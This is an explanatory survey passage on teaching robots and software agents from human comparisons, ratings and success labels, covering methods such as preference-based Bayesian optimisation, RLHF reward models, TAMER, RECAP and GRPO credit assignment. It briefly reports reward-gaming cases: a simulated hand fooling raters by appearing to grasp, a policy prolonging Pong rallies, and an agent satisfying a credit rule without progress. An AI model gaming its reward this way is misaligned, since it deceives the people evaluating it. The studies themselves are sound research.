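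Wearers could also suggest a change, such as a longer step, and the algorithm recorded the suggested gait as better than the one they had just tried. Pepper's teachers had wanted to give this kind of correction. Wearers could give it because the researchers had picked settings that people could understand.

Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials. Then, without being told that the tuning was over, they compared their final gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the final gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. Overall, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, far more than chance would give, though any one person would have a one-in-sixteen chance of choosing it every time even if it were no better than the random gaits. The final step lengths ranged from 8 to 18 centimetres, almost the whole permitted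 range, so an average gait would probably have suited few of them.

In a newer approach, Liu, Li and colleagues (*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, 2026) choose each trial by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each candidate's estimated utility and taking the highest total. They tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons, and five people who already knew the device preferred the result to random settings 90.7% of the time. In treadmill tests with only two or three of them, walking with the tuned device took 9% to 13% less energy than walking without it.

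*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) lets people report a crash as well as a preference. The computer treats a crashed trial as worse than every successful one, so after eight successes a single crash report adds eight comparisons. On a motorised pendulum that had to swing itself upright, this cut the failures from 8 to 4 in 20 trials, and from 8 to 6 when the pendulum carried an extra weight. Three laboratory members also tuned a drone's backflip in 15 trials each, without having to define a good flip. They ended with a small flip, a round one and a fast one.

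### What the settings cannot reach

Like Pepper's optimiser, these methods don't require anyone to identify the faulty component, because the computer makes the changes itself and uses the person's answers to determine which ones helped. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), people tuning a controller don't need to know its formula, as long as they can adjust some of its settings and see the results.

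A fault elsewhere does little harm to the learning if it is equally likely under every parameter set. If a sticking wheel spoils one run in ten, the ratings for all the sets fall by a similar amount and their order stays the same. The order could change if the robot happens to be using the fast set each time the wheel sticks. APPLE made 30% of its choices at random in the physical training, which makes such a coincidence less likely but does not fix the wheel.

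Wang and colleagues encountered a fault of this kind. On most of the simulated courses where APPLE did worse, the global planner switched back and forth between two routes, which disrupted the local planner. The eight settings belong to the local planner, so ratings could at best identify the set of values that worked least badly despite the switching.

Changing the planner's settings cannot fix some perception errors. If the laser passes through a glass door, a wider safety margin does not help, because the planner has no obstacle to put a margin around. A lower speed only softens the collision. Changing the settings can also hide an error. If the robot misjudges its position by ten centimetres, a wider margin prevents most collisions and improves the ratings, but the robot then avoids narrow doorways that it could fit through.

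Lu and colleagues' tests suggest how much problems outside the planner can matter. In simulation, their best method for choosing settings got the DWA planner to the goal in 87% of runs. On two physical courses, DWA succeeded in only one run out of six, while two other local planners, tuned the same way, succeeded in all six. They attribute the gap to small errors in the robot's estimate of its position, which distort the obstacle map that DWA depends on. The successful planners work mainly from the laser scan. This explanation is plausible, but the planners' code also differed, and nobody tested DWA with a corrected position. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (2025) raises a similar concern, that work on tuning often overlooks the limits of the controller that carries out the plan.

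The other limit is the number of trials. A choice between two gaits can at most halve the possibilities, so singling out one gait in a million takes at least 20 comparisons, even if the questions are ideal and every answer is correct. Each further setting with ten possible values adds more than three comparisons. Real answers are less reliable, and after 20 or 30 comparisons the exoskeleton wearers had probably found good gaits rather than the best ones. Menn and colleagues allowed ten trials per setting in their simulated benchmarks. At that rate, tuning DWA's eight settings for one kind of place would take 80 trials. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned physical systems by related methods, and the vast majority adjusted fewer than ten settings.

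## Comparing video clips to learn a reward

The exoskeleton had six adjustable settings and Pepper's arm had 150. A neural network that controls a robot can have millions of connections and may need hundreds of hours of practice, far more than anyone could judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. The network controlling the robot, called the policy, then learned from the reward model's scores, and people judged less than 1% of what it did.

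Most of the raters were contractors who did not know how the system learned. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips and chose the better one in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds.

### From choices to step rewards

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
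2. The computer picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and sends them to a person. She chooses one, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to agree with the choices so far.

People judge whole clips, but the reward model gives a number to each step. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects the two. It resembles the Elo system for rating chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If R₁ is the sum of the step rewards in clip 1 and R₂ the sum in clip 2, then

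P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the steps of clip 1 have rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and those of clip 2 have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2 and 1, so the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses clip 1, training pushes the reward of each of its steps up in proportion to the remaining 27%, and pushes the reward of each step in clip 2 down equally hard. If the person chooses clip 2, the pushes reverse and are almost three times as strong. Every step in a clip gets the same push because only the total enters the formula, so a single comparison does not distinguish the good steps in a clip from the bad ones.

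Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This raises the expected rate at which a clip that is 10 points ahead loses from one in 22,000 comparisons to about one in 20. Without the assumption, one careless click could distort the reward model.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on a programmer's reward. People's answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as error-free answers from a computer, except on a task with a four-legged robot. There they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. However, each test with people was a single run, and an author gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks.

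The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could backflip repeatedly, landing upright. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result shows that choosing between clips can define a complicated movement, but not that non-experts could have taught it.

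### Different step rewards with the same total

Suppose a clip consists of a reach and a grip. One reward model gives them rewards of 1 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. Both total 4, so if the models also agree on another clip's total, they predict the same preference between the two clips. We can't tell from the person's answers to such comparisons whether the reach or the grip deserves the credit.

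A clip with two reaches and no grip distinguishes the two models. The first model gives it 2 points and the second gives it 6. If people compare this clip with the original, which includes a grip, the first model predicts that they will choose the original 88% of the time, and the second predicts 12%. If three people in a row choose the original, the evidence favours the first model by about 400 to 1. Comparing clips that combine the same steps in different proportions thus helps determine how much credit each step should get.

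This works only if the steps sometimes occur separately. If the robot grips every time it reaches, comparisons can't show which of the two people prefer. A reward model that wrongly credits reaching may be harmless while the robot keeps doing both, but it matters once the policy learns to collect reward by reaching repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training lets people correct the reward model as new behaviour appears.

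*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes geometrically how comparisons narrow the possible rewards. If people make no mistakes, each comparison rules out every reward that would score the rejected clip higher. In the example, choosing the grip rules out all rewards in which a reach earns more than a grip, which is half the possibilities. Demonstrations of the task narrowed the possibilities more than comparisons did with only five answers, but comparisons narrowed them the most with unlimited answers.

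Even then, some ambiguity remains if all the feedback comes from one environment. For instance, if the mug always stands on a red mat, a robot may learn a reward for approaching the mat. The robot would learn more from clips in which the mat has been moved than from many more clips of the same kitchen. Larian and colleagues therefore recommend choosing varied environments as well as varied comparisons.

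Some preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for single steps. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes an attempt to teach Hopper a double backflip with 300 human answers. The robot's posture in the second rotation can look the same as in the first, so a reward for single steps cannot count rotations. A policy trained with such a reward failed to learn the movement, while one trained with a reward model that used earlier steps succeeded.

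### From single moments to clips

Asking about single actions is one way to avoid dividing credit within a clip. Knox and Stone (2009) did this with TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They pointed out that a trainer who knows that an agent did badly, but not why, can give negative feedback more easily than advice.

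In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, people trained a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The instructions gave trainers without a computer science background about ten minutes to practise and about fifteen to train. All trainers judged each placement while the next piece fell. TAMER learned to predict their feedback for each possible placement and chose the placement with the highest prediction. Like APPLE, it used only the prediction for the immediate step and relied on the trainer to think ahead. APPLE also learned from silence, but TAMER did not, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

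When a robot acts several times a second, a trainer can't respond to each action, so TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over recent time steps. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method, which uses a probability distribution f for the delay between an action and the feedback on it. A time step that began b seconds before the feedback and ended a seconds before it gets a share of the credit equal to the area under f between a and b.

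*Deep TAMER* (2017), which used neural networks to learn a bowling video game from human feedback, tried two distributions. One is uniform between 0.28 and 4 seconds. The other is a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. They divide the credit very differently:

| Time before the feedback | Share under the uniform distribution | Share under the gamma distribution |
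|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 6% | 53% |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 13% | 34% |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 13% | 10% |
| 1.5 to 4 s | 67% | 3% |

If a trainer takes two seconds to react, the gamma distribution gives more than 99% of the credit to steps after the action she was judging. The uniform distribution is less sensitive to reaction time but also credits many irrelevant steps. With either distribution, the errors can average out over many presses if different irrelevant steps surround the important one each time.

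Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes the usual problem of assigning credit over a long history. That is reasonable for Tetris, where a bad placement is visible as soon as the piece lands. It is less convincing for the mug-fetching robot, whose owner may not see the effect of an early perception error until the robot's hand closes and misses the mug. Modelling her reaction time is not enough to trace the failure back to that error.

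Clips let people see a movement together with some of its consequences. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons of single frames to match the results from clips. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per comparison, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this was true, which is sensible when human time is the main constraint.

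### What one judgement per episode can teach

A whole episode includes all the consequences, but it also has the most steps to divide the credit among. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that learning is still possible if the score is the sum of the step rewards plus random noise, and the computer has a record of the situations and actions in the episode.

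Each episode then gives an equation. If three reaches and one grip score 5, and one reach and three grips score 7, a reach must be worth 1 and a grip 2. Real scores are noisy, so the computer collects many equations and finds the step rewards that give the smallest total squared error, a method called *least squares*.

Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the total reward it loses by not using the best policy from the start. Efroni and colleagues show that regret grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But the bound also grows with the number of distinct situations and actions, which is enormous for a robot with a camera.

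A household robot's owner is more likely to say "yes" or "no" than to give an exact total. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied one such label per episode. They assumed that the chance of a "yes" depends on a weighted sum of known features of the episode, which an S-shaped *logistic function* turns into a probability:

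P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ))

The features in the list φ describe the episode, and w contains their unknown weights. A feature can depend on the whole episode, such as whether the robot ever tipped the mug, so individual steps don't need their own rewards. Regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

The result has two major limitations. Someone must list the relevant features in advance, and finding the best next policy may take an impractical amount of computation. Chatterji and colleagues give a computationally efficient version, but its regret grows somewhat faster, and it requires features that add up over the steps and an environment in which the robot can explore all of them. The theory shows that a single "yes" or "no" contains enough information in principle, but not how many episodes a real robot would need.

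### Dividing an episode into segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied how much it helps to judge an episode in several parts. They divided an episode of H steps into m equal segments and gave the computer feedback on each. They found that the benefit depends on whether the feedback is a thumbs-up or a number.

When people give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, dividing each episode into more segments helps greatly. Suppose one policy's episodes are worth 10 points and a better policy's are worth 11. Under the logistic function, their thumbs-up rates are 99.995% and 99.998%, so nearly every label is the same. If a person instead judges each episode in ten equal segments, worth 1 point each for the first policy and 1.1 for the better one, the rates are 73% and 75%. That difference is still small, but detecting it takes about one seventieth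 as many labels.

In Du and colleagues' regret bound, this effect appears as the factor exp(H · r / 2m), where r is the largest possible step reward and m is the number of labels per episode. With the values from their experiments, H = 100 and r = 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion for one label per episode, 148 for five and 3.5 for twenty. They also proved that a factor close to this is unavoidable in some problems. In simulation, the regret fell rapidly as they added segments.

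The theory assumes that the standard for a thumbs-up never changes. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves, as some of Pepper's star raters later did. This is a problem for a computer that treats old and new ratings alike. But an owner who becomes stricter will still give a good robot a mixture of approval and disapproval, which is more informative than constant approval. Comparisons provide some of the same benefit without a changing standard, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two totals.

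When the feedback is a number, splitting an episode into more segments has little effect on regret, both in Du and colleagues' best bound and in their simulations. Suppose each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a variance of 1. A score for the whole episode then has a variance of 100. Scores for ten equal segments have a variance of 10 each, but adding them up to judge the episode brings the variance back to 100.

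This result probably doesn't carry over to people's numerical ratings, because it depends on noise building up step by step. A person's rating error may come mostly from how they use the scale, regardless of how long the clip is.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later extended both findings to problems with too many situations to list, as long as a known set of features describes them. It also allowed segments of unequal length, but the guarantee was best when the lengths were equal. The analysis does not include how easy a segment is to judge. Du and colleagues suggest showing people natural units of driving, such as parking or crossing a junction, and that may help more than making segments equal in length.

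The record of what the robot did matters as much as the label. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Zhuo and colleagues that if the computer receives only each episode's total reward, without the situations and actions, regret grows exponentially with episode length in the worst case.

### Learning from failed attempts

Christiano and colleagues' reward models each learned one task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a general reward model on more than a million recorded attempts by 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model, Robometer, takes an instruction and a video and estimates how far the task has progressed by each frame.

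Successful attempts are easy to label, because each frame's progress can be set by its position in the video. The fourth of eight frames, for example, gets a label of 4/8. This rule is crude, since a robot that spends half its time approaching a mug is labelled as half finished before touching it. The rule doesn't work for failed attempts, because a robot may grasp the mug, drop it and end up further from the goal than before.

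Liang and colleagues used comparisons to learn from the failures. Nobody had to watch new pairs, because the computer built them from existing data in three ways:

- It paired a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, such as a success with a failure.
- It paired a video that matched the instruction with a video of a different task.
- It played part of a successful video backwards and ranked the original above it.

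Unlike Christiano and colleagues' reward model, Robometer predicts the better video with a separate output, rather than by adding up its progress estimates. This output shares most of the network with the one that estimates progress, so learning to compare videos also changes the progress estimates.

Robometer's rankings of attempts agreed with the true order 14% better on average than those of earlier reward models. Robots that learned with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots that used the best alternative in each kind of test. These gains suggest that comparisons are useful even when they come from old success labels rather than from people watching clips.

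Robometer still makes mistakes that can harm training. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested it on a robot's failed attempt to pour the contents of a cup into a box. A person had given the attempt a *partial-credit label* of 0.4, on a scale where 1 means success. Robometer's estimate rose to 0.77, apparently because the cup moved in the right way. In a cup-stacking task, it estimated about 0.5 before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training with that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

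They then retrained Robometer using partial-credit labels for failures from four sources. An operator guided the robot's arm through mistakes by hand, a policy made its own mistakes, a person failed at the task without a robot, and a simulator produced failures and labelled them automatically. They used each retrained reward model, together with a human success label for each episode, to supervise a robot's learning on three tasks.

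The robots succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer, and in 60% to 73.3% with the retrained versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average but took the most work. With 60 trials for each source, the gap between 60% and 73.3% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish which source is best. The improvement over the original is more convincing, although part of it comes from the original's very poor result on cup-stacking.

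Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also tested the reward models on 250 recorded attempts with partial-credit labels. A reward model's score on those recordings only loosely predicted how well a robot trained with it performed. Someone choosing a reward model therefore still has to train a policy with it and test that policy.

Partial credit separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which Pepper's teachers also tried to do with stars. But the credit still applies to the whole attempt, so a label of 0.4 for the pour doesn't show whether the robot misjudged the position of the box or tilted the cup too little.

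### Using comparisons only to guide exploration

A policy that maximises a learned reward can pick up its raters' mistakes. For example, a simulated hand fooled people by only appearing to grasp a ball. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), which reduces this risk by keeping people's answers out of the reward and using them only to influence where the robot explores.

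People see two situations that the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal. A network trained on these choices, again with the Bradley–Terry model, estimates how far any situation is from the goal. The robot returns to a situation that seems close and tries random actions from there.

The method usually picks the most promising situation. If three situations have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, the robot returns to them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time under a typical setting. When people have ranked the situations wrongly, the robot still occasionally explores from the right one.

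The policy itself learns by *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose the robot tries to put a mug on a shelf but leaves it on the table. The computer stores the attempt as a correct example of putting a mug on the table. This label is correct regardless of how people judged the attempt. As the robot explores more widely, it eventually collects examples of putting the mug on the shelf.

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE with 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers about a robot in a simulated kitchen. They suggested that each person give about 30 answers, which took less than two minutes. The robot learned the task, and did so better than with answers from a simple formula. In other simulations, adding large amounts of random error to the answers slowed learning but did not stop the robot from finding a solution.

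On a physical robot, HuGE learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 answers over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 answers over 6 hours. Both experiments started from five demonstrations. Relying on exploration makes learning slow on a real robot, where bad advice that would waste a few minutes in a simulator can waste a day.

HuGE also needs a goal the computer can recognise as a particular situation, such as a mug on a shelf. It learns how to reach that goal without learning whether people like how the robot does it. Slamming the mug down reaches the same goal as setting it down gently, so an owner who cares about the difference would need another way to teach the robot.

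## Turning one success label per episode into credit for each action

Physical Intelligence's robot arms receive 10,000 commands in the 200 seconds allowed for making an espresso, but each attempt gets only one success label. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn such labels into a signal for each action.

They call the training method RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning). It trains π*0.6, an end-to-end policy related to π0. RECAP uses success labels where other systems train a reward model on comparisons, and it repeats three stages:

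1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over the arms to correct a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the attempts so far, along with expert demonstrations.
3. The value function provides an advantage for each action, and the policy trains on the actions and their advantages.

### From a label to an advantage

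Every step of an attempt earns a reward of −1 except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty, say −1,000, if it failed. With 40 steps to go before the last one, the remaining rewards add up to −40 in a successful attempt and −1,040 in a failed one. The person only labels the attempt a success or failure, and the −1 per step adds a preference for speed.

The value function predicts this total from the current camera images and the instruction. If all attempts that pass through a situation end 40 steps later, half in success and half in failure, the right prediction is the average, −540. A falling value can therefore mean that the robot will take longer, is more likely to fail, or both. Amin and colleagues rescale the values to between −1 and 0 because tasks differ in length, but this section keeps them in steps to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

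The advantage compares the predictions before and after a stretch of N steps:

A = (rewards during the N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the predicted value is −40, and ten steps later it is −25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5. The robot took ten steps and got fifteen steps closer to finishing, so it is five steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot instead knocks the cup over and the value after ten steps is −55, the advantage is −10 − 55 + 40 = −25. Both stretches could occur in the same attempt, so RECAP can encourage some actions in a failed attempt and discourage some in a successful one.

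When RECAP trains on a particular task, N is 50, or one second of movement at 50 commands a second. In an earlier stage, when the policy trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, RECAP calculates the advantage from the actual rewards up to the end of the episode. This is noisier but needs only one prediction per example.

### Telling the policy which actions were better

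RECAP next labels each advantage "positive" or "negative" by comparing it with a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set each task's threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they set it so that only about 10% did, because the robot already succeeded often but worked slowly. "Positive" therefore means better than most actions in that task, so if the threshold is +8, the stretch with an advantage of +5 counts as negative.

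In *advantage conditioning*, the policy receives the camera images, the instruction and the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" during training, and learns to reproduce the action that the robot or the expert took. During deployment, the text is always "Advantage: positive". The policy can learn from bad actions as well as good ones because the text labels which are which.

Suppose the robot reaches for a cup from the left 80% of the time and from the right 20% of the time. Reaching from the left is positive in 25% of cases and reaching from the right in 75%. Among the positive examples, the share that reach from the right is

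0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%

A policy that has learned these proportions will reach from the right 43% of the time when given the text "positive". Amin and colleagues can also exaggerate the shift without further training. A setting of 2 in their formula would raise the 43% to 69%, although high settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive. But if the robot never reaches from the right, there are no examples of that motion to label, so the method cannot make it more likely.

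The text does change what a policy does. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in a similar way, with a label for each stretch of 20 actions, and then changed only the text. On simulated tasks with altered lighting, camera positions and other conditions, the policy succeeded in 87.0% of attempts with the positive text, 82.9% with no text and 66.8% with the negative text. The 87.0% came from counting the top 30% of stretches as positive, and counting the top 20% or 40% gave about 84%.

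### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with one that had learned from demonstrations of the task but not yet from its own attempts. They measured success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with expert corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
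| Folding varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |

Failures fell by about half on espresso and on varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, which is a better sign of practical usefulness than a short test.

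The attempts with T-shirts and shorts give the clearest evidence about success labels, because no expert corrected the robot during them. The robot's success rate was already close to 90% before it began learning from its own attempts. It passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mostly made the robot faster. This shows that success labels and a step count can speed up a competent robot, which is much easier than teaching a robot a task it usually fails.

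In another experiment, Amin and colleagues targeted a single fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Stricter labels can direct training at a fault without anyone explaining it, because a fold with the collar facing down now ends in a penalty.

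It is unclear whether the robot learned to get the collar right from the labels alone. According to the main text, it learned without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, along with about 1,000 without. Experts may therefore have shown the robot how to do it.

### What the experts added

When an expert takes over, RECAP marks all of the expert's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts. The corrections can show the robot how to recover from a mistake or avoid a disaster, including movements it would rarely try by itself. In the cup example, an expert who reaches from the right provides the missing examples. Marking every correction as positive assumes that the expert's actions are good, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently. Taking over also interrupts the robot and does little to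 improve fine details such as speed.

For the espresso, varied laundry and box tasks, the experiments do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of the labels. All the tasks also began with demonstrations, and people had to reset the scene between attempts. The success labels in the evaluation required more than a quick look, since raters judged several aspects of quality and the researchers combined their answers. An owner could probably supply many of the labels, but RECAP's results don't show what a robot could learn from her labels alone.

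### Signs of failure and causes of failure

The value function learns what predicts failure, which may not be what causes it. Suppose the policy misjudges a cup's position early on, but nothing in the images looks wrong until the fingers miss the cup. The value stays high until the miss, so RECAP gives the negative advantage to the actions in the second before it.

More attempts can help place the blame closer to the original error. If a hand that approaches slightly too far to the left usually misses, the value function can learn to lower its prediction during the approach, provided the difference is visible in the camera images. Blaming the last second may still be useful, because the policy can learn to adjust the fingers before closing them, but this compensates for the bad approach without correcting it.

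Irrelevant features can also predict failure. If the robot fails more often in the evening, the value function may learn to predict failure when the window is dark. This mostly cancels out in the one-second advantage, because the dark window lowers the prediction equally before and after. The effect of a feature that changes during the attempt doesn't cancel out. If an operator tends to step into view just before stopping a hopeless attempt, the value may fall as the operator appears, and whatever the robot was doing at that moment gets blamed for the drop.

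Zhao and colleagues compared their value function with an adaptation of RECAP's, using the same policy design and recorded attempts. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.0% and 84.7% of simulated attempts, respectively. They attribute the gap of 2.3 percentage points partly to visual features that respond less to the background. However, the gap shrank by 1.5 points when they kept those features and only stopped training the value function to predict the results of the robot's actions. The features can therefore explain at most about 0.8 points, which is close to the variation between training runs. This is weak evidence that responding less to the background helps, but it suggests that a value function benefits from learning what actions do as well as how episodes end.

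### How much wrong labels matter

Zhao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the "positive" and "negative" labels that their value function had given to stretches of the robot's own actions, and trained a new policy each time.

| Labels on the robot's actions | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% |
| Shuffled within each task | 81.7% |
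| No labels | 81.6% |

Shuffled labels worked no better than no labels, so the benefit came from the information in the labels rather than from the extra text. Flipping one label in ten removed about 60% of that benefit. The loss is surprisingly large for such a small error rate, partly because most stretches are negative. Of every 1,000 stretches, 300 are originally labelled positive and 700 negative. If the flips fall evenly, 30 positive stretches become negative and 70 negative ones become positive. The policy then has 340 examples labelled positive, about a fifth of them wrongly. With 20% of labels flipped, more than a third are wrong.

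Zhao and colleagues flipped labels after the value function had finished, so it could not average out the errors. A person's mistakes enter earlier, and their effect could be smaller or larger. Suppose she mislabels one attempt in ten at random. A situation that always leads to success then appears to succeed 90% of the time, and one that always leads to failure appears to succeed 10% of the time. The difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 80, but the order stays the same. With enough attempts, the value function can average out such errors, though it needs roughly one and a half times as many attempts for the same precision.

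Mistakes that follow a pattern don't average out. If the rater can't see the back of a shirt and passes every one that looks neat from the front, the value function will learn to rate those shirts highly even when the back is crumpled. The flipping test doesn't cover this case, and more labels from the same viewpoint wouldn't help.

### When the recording gives the label away

Even with correct labels, a robot can learn the wrong lesson if successes and failures end differently in the recordings. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,718 labelled recordings of low-cost robot arms, comprising 600 demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by seven policies at 12 tasks. An operator labelled each attempt successful, suboptimal or failed. Recordings of completed tasks stop on completion, but recordings of failures continue until the operator stopped the robot.

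Consequently, a model can often predict the label from the length of the recording or from idle movement at the end. If the robot drops a ring after 10 seconds and the operator stops it at 40 seconds, three quarters of the recording shows what happened after the mistake. A value function that takes one moment at a time as input can't measure the length, but it can learn to predict failure from an idle arm. That prediction is correct but almost useless for training, because by then the robot has already dropped the ring. Selvaraj and colleagues recommend cutting the recordings or matching their lengths before training.

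The dataset contains other clues of this kind. On some of the robots, a misaligned or slightly blurry camera affected every policy except one, so a model may be able to identify the policy from the images. If the exception succeeds more or less often than the other policies, the camera view will help predict success without providing any information about the robot's actions.

What counts as success also affects what a robot can learn. The dataset's ready-made reward is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a suboptimal one. On the towel-folding task, the operator judged 39 of the robots' 108 completed folds suboptimal. A policy trained on that reward would get no more credit for those folds than for leaving the towel untouched.

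### When every attempt fails

On one task, clipping a cable into place, all 270 of the robot's attempts in the dataset failed, so their labels don't distinguish better actions from worse ones. A perfect predictor of those failures would give every action an advantage of zero, since no action made the outcome better or worse than expected. RECAP's threshold would still mark a fixed share of the actions as positive, largely because of small prediction errors. Demonstrations help somewhat, because the value function can learn that situations resembling a successful demonstration are promising.

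The same problem arises with software agents. A common training method, GRPO, has an agent make several attempts at a task and compares each outcome with the group's average. In a simple version with scores of 1 and 0, if four of eight attempts succeed, every step of a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every step of a failed one −1. If all eight fail, every step gets zero. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, found that this happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on a set of text-only household tasks and in 14 of the first 16 on a set of text-only shopping tasks.

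Fan and colleagues get the missing signal from a *decision model*, a program that answers yes/no questions with a probability. It reads a log of the agent's actions and their results, and for each step it answers the question "did this step make progress toward completing the task?" The step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where p is the probability of a yes, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in the group. Suppose μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.2. A step that goes to a new place and scores 0.48 gets a credit of +1.65, and a step that does nothing and scores 0.06 gets −0.45. The computer multiplies the credit by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual advantage. This works even when all eight attempts fail, because the steps still differ from one another.

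In the nine household groups that failed completely, going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the tenth of steps that received the most credit. After training, the agent succeeded 92.9% of the time in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 63.7% for GRPO alone. On the shopping tasks, its success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

The shopping tasks also exposed a problem with the method, which compared all steps with one another. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46. The comparison therefore taught the agent to search more and buy less. In a trial run, the number of purchases in 128 episodes fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds of training. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches.

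In another experiment, a simple rule replaced the decision model and gave credit to any valid step that had an effect and was not a repeat. The agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. Partway through training, its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with the decision model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are large.

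The decision model still relies on the overall judgement, because the last line of the log records whether the attempt succeeded. On the household tasks, the outcome had little influence, explaining only 7% of the variation in scores, compared with 39% for the kind of step. On the shopping tasks, however, the question includes an instruction to treat the purchased product as the right one if the attempt succeeded, so a wrong success label would lead the model to credit the wrong purchase.

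The paper's title is too strong for physical robots. The text worlds accurately report what each action did, but a household robot would need a component to log this. If its vision software mistakes a bowl for a mug, the log will show that the robot picked up the mug, and the decision model will probably count that as progress. The method may then assign credit over time quite well while hiding which component is faulty.

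### Labels on individual actions

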